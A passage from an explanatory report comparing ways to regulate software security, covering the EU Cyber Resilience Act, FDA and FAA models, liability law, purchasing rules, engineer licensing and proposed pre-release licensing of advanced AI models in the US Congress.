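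The Commission repeated the December 2027 date when it published its guidance in July 2026. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presents the guidance's 67 worked examples as part of a simplification drive, alongside the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals from November 2025. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that authorities and notified bodies are likely to look to it, much as device makers look to the FDA's guidance.

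### Costs and benefits

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion in total, in a market with a turnover of about €1.5 trillion. It expected companies to save roughly €180 billion to €290 billion a year through fewer security incidents. Even if the €29 billion recurred every year, about a sixth of the lower savings estimate would cover it.

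The Commission had to assume how many incidents better products would prevent, and its assumption is doubtful. The Act does much less about stolen passwords and badly configured servers, and the studies of certified products described earlier can't provide the actual number. The benefits will also arrive slowly, because products sold before December 2027 can stay in use for years without meeting the new requirements.

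### Compared with DO-178C and FDA review

| | DO-178C, Level A | FDA, Enhanced documentation | Cyber Resilience Act, unlisted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | System safety assessment | Risk management file | Cybersecurity risk assessment |
| Design evidence | Traceability from requirements to code and tests | Requirements, detailed design and test records | Description of design and architecture, and test reports |
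| Measure of test coverage | MC/DC | Maker decides | Maker decides |
| Who sees the evidence before sale | FAA staff or authorised company engineers | FDA reviewers | Nobody outside the maker |
| Fixes after sale | FAA can order repairs | Recalls, and security updates for connected devices | Free security updates, normally for at least five years |

The Act borrows most from Europe's rules for medical devices, which also use risk classes, notified bodies and the CE mark. Its requirements for a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities resemble those Congress set for connected medical devices in 2022. Like the FAA and the FDA, the EU leaves technical detail to voluntary standards.

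The Act takes much less from DO-178C. It does not require a maker to link each requirement to code and tests, measure test coverage, or have someone other than the programmer check the work. If the maker of the note-taking app forgot to consider malicious notes, nobody else would have to check for the omission, and an attacker could be the first to find it. An FDA reviewer would have read the file, but might also have missed the omission.

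In return, the Act requires more of makers after sale, including a minimum period of free updates, which neither DO-178C nor the FDA's documentation guidance sets. This approach suits software whose worst flaws often appear only in use, and it avoids delaying the patches that fix them. However, it does not protect users who are attacked before a patch is available.

### Small firms and volunteers

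A developer who sells 500 copies of an app at €10 each has to meet the same security requirements as Microsoft, including the five-year minimum support period. Some developers may decide that €5,000 in revenue doesn't justify the work and withdraw the app. Lawmakers reduced the paperwork for small firms but kept the security requirements, because a flaw in a small company's app can harm its users just as much. Small firms will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must charge them lower fees. Authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

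The Act exempts volunteers who don't make money from their software. It may still affect them, because thousands of companies will have to investigate the free components in their products. Some companies will send volunteers useful fixes, as the Act requires, and others may send questionnaires that the volunteers have no obligation to answer.

### Reporting flaws before a fix exists

Dozens of security specialists argued in an open letter in October 2023 that the reporting rule would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws. A spy who stole the list could learn which products to attack, and an agency might use the flaws itself.

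The rule covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows about each of them. The first warning needs no technical detail, according to Brombach. A national team can delay passing on a report for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA receives only general information until the danger has passed. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. A flaw that one attacker is using quietly against a few targets becomes far more dangerous if many others find out, and even the product's name and the general nature of the flaw would be enough for them to know where to look. Whether the warnings are worth that risk depends on how often other countries' teams can protect people before a fix is ready, and the platform is too new to show this.

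### Self-declaration

Self-declaration lets a careless company approve its own product. Once the right standards exist, makers of important software such as operating systems and browsers can use it too. One reason to allow self-declaration is that no plausible number of assessors could examine every app. Another is that outside assessors have a mixed record, as the American health-record scheme showed.

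To enforce a signed declaration, authorities will be able to demand the technical documentation, order the maker to withdraw the product, and fine the maker up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They must also carry out coordinated checks of whole categories of product, and may buy samples under a false identity so that the maker cannot prepare a special version. These checks could catch the kind of cheating alleged in the health-record cases, if national authorities hire people who can reverse-engineer the software.

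## Could a regulator like the FAA or the FDA cover business software?

A regulator could set and enforce security rules for business software, but it could not approve every program before sale. Most business software has no fixed use to judge it against, and its makers release new versions faster than officials could review them. Approval before sale is realistic only for a small number of programs whose failure would harm many people at once.

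### The case for a regulator

A buyer can see how fast a program runs but not how secure it is. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025), in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, argue that makers therefore earn little from extra security, while a company that releases early can win customers before its rivals have finished testing. Even government buyers can miss glaring defects. In 2015 a Virginia state agency examined the WINvote, a voting machine used in American elections for more than ten years. Its wireless password was "abcde", its administrator password was "admin", and nobody had patched its copy of Windows since 2004.

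Makers also escape most of the losses. A typical contract caps the maker's liability at the price of the software, and the customer pays to test and install each patch. After the July 2024 outage, most legal experts thought CrowdStrike's terms protected it from owing customers more than they had paid for the product. Delta Air Lines has challenged this, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it proceed with a claim of gross negligence.

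Supporters of regulation point to industries that became safer under it. According to Leverett and colleagues, car makers competed on chromium trim rather than seat belts until governments stepped in. The United States at first expected crash tests to be enough, then found that it also had to force makers to recall unsafe cars. Road deaths in the EU halved in the 15 years to 2017, to about 25,000 a year, though better roads and medical care must have contributed. A software regulator would find it harder to tell whether its rules were working, because nobody counts the victims of insecure software the way police count road deaths.

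### No fixed use and no fixed setting

The FAA and the FDA judge a product by its stated use, but a database may hold recipes, payrolls or blood groups, and its maker may never learn which. Nobody could write a complete list of hazards to trace its requirements back to.

A regulator could instead forbid faults that are dangerous in almost any use. Since April 2024, Britain has banned default passwords shared by every unit of a consumer smart device. A regulator could also forbid buffer overflows, which were among the most common weaknesses even in certified products. The computer scientist Tony Hoare complained in 1980 that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out the check against them "would have long been against the law".

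DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a 2024 review of 123 writings, describes a trade-off in such rules. Companies and inspectors can easily check a short, specific list, but a program can satisfy the list and still have a badly flawed design. A broad principle such as "secure by design" covers design flaws too, but leaves both sides unsure what counts as compliance. A regulator of business software could therefore reduce common flaws, but it could not determine that a program is safe for a particular job.

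The harm also depends on the customer's setup. The same program may be secure in one office but not in another, where somebody chose a weak password. Some faults arise only when two products are used together, and each maker can then blame the other. One answer is to regulate whoever runs the system. Leverett and colleagues note that bank regulators typically make banks repay victims of fraud, whichever supplier was at fault, and leave the banks to deal with their suppliers. That works for a large bank, which can bargain with its suppliers, but much less well for a small hospital. The maker still controls the default settings, and the EU's requirement that these be secure leaves customers fewer chances to make a mistake.

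### Too many releases and too few engineers

In 2024 the FDA's device centre received about nine submissions for each employee. A software regulator covering 50,000 products with monthly releases would have 600,000 releases a year to review. At the FDA's rate, it would need about 67,000 staff, some 30 times as many as the device centre had.

A regulator could avoid reviewing every release by examining a few hundred software makers instead. Before the 2024 outage, an auditor could have asked whether CrowdStrike tried each update file on a small group of computers before sending it to everyone. The company did not do so then, but it introduced staged releases afterwards.

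Even a small regulator would have trouble hiring. In 2017 Leverett and colleagues wrote that the typical European medical-device regulator employed no engineers and that the FDA apparently employed two. The FDA figure is hard to believe of an agency that reviews thousands of technical files a year, and it may count only security specialists. The reasons they gave for the shortage are more convincing. Government pay often can't compete with industry's, and in some civil services an engineer can't be promoted beyond a specialist post. Companies were also short of security specialists. A power-equipment maker with 100,000 employees might have had three or four, so a new regulator would compete for staff with the firms it oversaw.

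### Large firms, volunteers and free speech

Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, a 2023 opinion piece against the US government's plans for software liability, argues that large companies can cope with regulation but small firms and individual programmers often can't. Fewer people would then write software, and the surviving companies would face less competition. Leverett and colleagues argue that compliance rules also encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Lighter duties for small firms would help, but a tiny company's program may run on millions of computers, so a threshold based on installations would fit the risk better than one based on revenue.

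Volunteers who write free software need different rules from the companies that sell products containing it. In 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in log4j, a free component inside a vast number of commercial products. Companies struggled to work out which of their systems contained log4j, and attackers kept exploiting the flaw throughout the following year. A duty on the companies that sold those products might have sped up the search, while punishing the volunteers who wrote log4j would not have. The EU's new rules for products now place duties on the companies.

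Badly designed rules can also make things worse. American electricity rules required power companies to secure any plant able to restart while the grid was down, but did not let them pass the cost on to customers. Leverett and colleagues report that some plant managers avoided the expense by removing the diesel generators that let their plants restart this way. This made the grid more fragile. The regulator could have prevented it by letting companies recover the cost, so the case is more a warning about incentives than an argument against regulation.

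In the United States, opponents can also invoke the First Amendment. Techdirt argues that programmers make expressive choices, as authors do, so a law on how to write code would conflict with the amendment's protection of free speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that code is speech, but it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. By that reasoning, a ban on shared default passwords would probably survive a challenge, while a rule on which programming language to use would be more likely to be struck down. The FDA has regulated software in medical devices for decades, and the First Amendment has not stopped it.

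### One regulator or many

The European Commission's research centre asked Leverett and colleagues in 2016 how the EU should organise this work. The EU could create one powerful cybersecurity regulator for every sector, put security specialists inside each existing regulator, or mix the two.

Sector regulators understand the harm in their own field and control more of its causes than a single software regulator would. A road-safety agency, for example, can set rules for drivers and speed limits as well as for cars. A single regulator would make better use of scarce experts and could deal with products, such as operating systems, that every sector uses. But its priorities would affect every sector. When Britain planned to put a smart electricity meter in every home, its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, helped to redesign the security. According to Leverett and colleagues, the new design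 focused on stopping a hostile state from cutting off the supply, and did little to prevent customers from stealing electricity or suppliers from cheating customers.

Leverett and colleagues recommended a few general laws on liability, the disclosure of flaws and software updates, with sector regulators writing the detailed rules. A new European Safety and Security Engineering Agency would advise all the regulators, gather data on flaws and accidents, and harmonise test methods, but would not approve products itself. Leverett and colleagues preferred a new agency to a merger of old ones because the countries that host the existing agencies would normally veto their closure.

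The EU gave ENISA, its existing cybersecurity agency, a permanent mandate in 2019 instead of creating the agency, and later put ENISA in charge of the platform for reporting exploited flaws. The EU's rules otherwise look much like the proposed mixture, with one general law for most products and separate security rules for aircraft, medical devices and cars. But the EU has no shared pool of engineers, so each national authority has to find its own.

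### Making vendors pay

Under liability law, a maker compensates the people its product injures instead of proving compliance in advance. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to stop software publishers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. A safe harbour would protect companies that followed recognised secure practices from liability lawsuits. Congress passed no such law before the administration left office in January 2025, and Biczók and colleagues found three months later that vendors still bore little of the cost of faulty software. American courts mostly treat software as a service, so a claimant has to prove negligence, not just a defect.

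Biczók and colleagues describe a compromise proposed by Jim Dempsey, with a "floor" and a "ceiling" for liability. A company that ships a router with a widely known password would be below the floor and liable. One that followed recognised practices but missed an entirely new kind of attack would be above the ceiling and protected. Courts would decide the cases in between. Biczók and colleagues would also cap the liability of makers who pass an audit. The cap would encourage makers to get audited, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, which is already a problem with security certificates.

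The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence, and a contract can't take that right away. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It excludes free software supplied outside any commercial activity.

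If criminals used a defect in a backup program to encrypt a family's photographs and a hospital's records, the family could claim for the photographs under the directive. A patient harmed during treatment could also claim if they could show that the defect caused the injury. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of cancelled operations, and an airline could not use it to recover its losses from crashed computers. Recovering most of the losses from an outage like CrowdStrike's would still depend on contracts and national law.

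Lawsuits are a crude remedy even where the law allows them. DFRLab cites American government research that put the median cost of a cyber incident between $50,000 and $250,000, and the mean between $400,000 and $7 million. Many victims therefore lose too little to justify a technical lawsuit, while a few lose very large sums. Courts would also have to decide whether a software maker should pay as much for an attack by a foreign intelligence service as for one by an ordinary criminal.

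### Purchasing rules and voluntary codes

A government can change how companies make software, without regulating them, by refusing to buy insecure products. After a presidential order in 2021, the United States began in 2024 to require companies selling software to federal agencies to sign a form stating that they followed certain practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, such as protecting the computers on which they build programs. Nobody routinely checked the statements, but a false one could have exposed the company to a fraud case like Illumina's. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it burdensome, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The form was compulsory for too short a time to show whether it improved any software, but its withdrawal shows how easily a new administration can undo a purchasing rule.

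Britain chose a voluntary code, with no penalty for software makers that break it. The Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, contains 14 principles on design, build systems, maintenance and communication with customers. One is that makers should give at least a year's notice before they stop supporting a product. The code's main use may be to give buyers a ready-made list of demands, which helps only those whose contracts are large enough for the maker to listen.

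### Licensing engineers and learning from mistakes

California began to license civil engineers after the St Francis Dam collapsed in 1928 and killed about 400 people. Warden, in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, explains why licensing software engineers is harder. The United States has about two million of them, ten times the number of civil engineers, and many are self-taught. Many people also work on the same code, and an executive can overrule any engineer who objects. There is also little demand for a licence. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

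Warden proposes voluntary accreditation instead, under which each project would have one named owner who could veto decisions that affect safety. A company could still dismiss the owner, but a written objection would help anyone who later sued. This would have little effect on a product with no obvious danger, because its owner might see nothing to object to.

Aviation's practice of learning from mistakes would transfer more easily. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system in which pilots and controllers describe their own errors, and the FAA generally does not use the reports to punish them. Warden wants something similar for software. Leverett and colleagues note that penetration testers often find the same flaw at several clients, but each client may refuse to let them tell the software's maker. A confidential channel would let testers report the flaw without naming the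 client.

The United States has also tried accident investigation. In 2022 it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the body that investigates air crashes. The board published three reports, including one on log4j, but could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An investigator of software failures would need legal powers and independence similar to those of air-crash investigators, and the government could provide both without having to approve any product.

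### Licensing AI models

The most serious proposals for approval before release concern AI models. In his 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk, set standards for testing and disclosure, and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before sale. He argued that, after an accident, courts would struggle to work out how a complex machine-learning program had gone wrong.

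Something like this has since happened without a law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, and in July, according to Axios, the government cleared it for broad release. The Center for American Progress argues that such reviews have become a licensing system in practice. Companies are formally free to refuse, but an informal system has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

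The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts proposals from two AI developers. Anthropic proposed a testing regime explicitly modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. OpenAI's plan included an outside evaluator, but it could not block anything.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI bills now in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

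- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This is the closest to the FDA's premarket approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. The arrangement resembles Boeing's certification unit, except that the evaluators would work for the government. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.
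- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers, as MONITOR also does.

These organisations would have a conflict of interest like that of notified bodies if developers chose and paid them.

Some objections to regulating business software apply less to AI models. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator could examine each important release. The lack of a fixed use also matters less, because lawmakers can base the rules on the harm they fear. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, provided for assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Regulators of ordinary software could likewise assess whether a program's failure could stop hospitals or payments nationwide. But the evidence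 that an AI model is safe would be weaker than the evidence for an aircraft, because an evaluator who fails to get a model to break into a network may only have asked in the wrong way.

Opponents of such a regulator expect it to cause delays. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* points out that the FDA approves about as many new drugs as it did ten years ago, although companies are developing far more. More of those candidates may have failed, so the comparison does not show that the agency held back good drugs. Delay is still a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because a model can be out of date within months. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act worry about a different delay, because most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

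*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a more drastic bill that would permanently ban such systems and create a Cabinet-level department for AI. None of these bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had passed House committees but none had reached the floor. Any that fail to pass will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

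### Which instrument for which software

The choices in this table rest on the arguments for each instrument, because nobody has compared the instruments on similar software.

| Kind of software | Best-suited instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems, security programs and others with deep control of many computers | Outside audits of how the maker tests and releases updates, with compulsory incident reports | A sound process can still let through a bad release |
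| Office programs, phone apps and games | Basic rules that the maker declares it has met, with liability for injury and lost personal data | Careless makers may expect nobody to check |
| Software that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on | Sector regulators' rules for the organisation that runs it | Small organisations can't make demands of large suppliers |
| Software written to order for a government or company | Contract terms and signed statements about security | The buyer needs experts to write and enforce them |
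| Free software from volunteers | No duties for the authors, but duties for companies that sell products containing it | Nobody has to check a program that people download directly |
| The most capable AI models | Government tests before release, with power to block | Tests can miss a dangerous ability |
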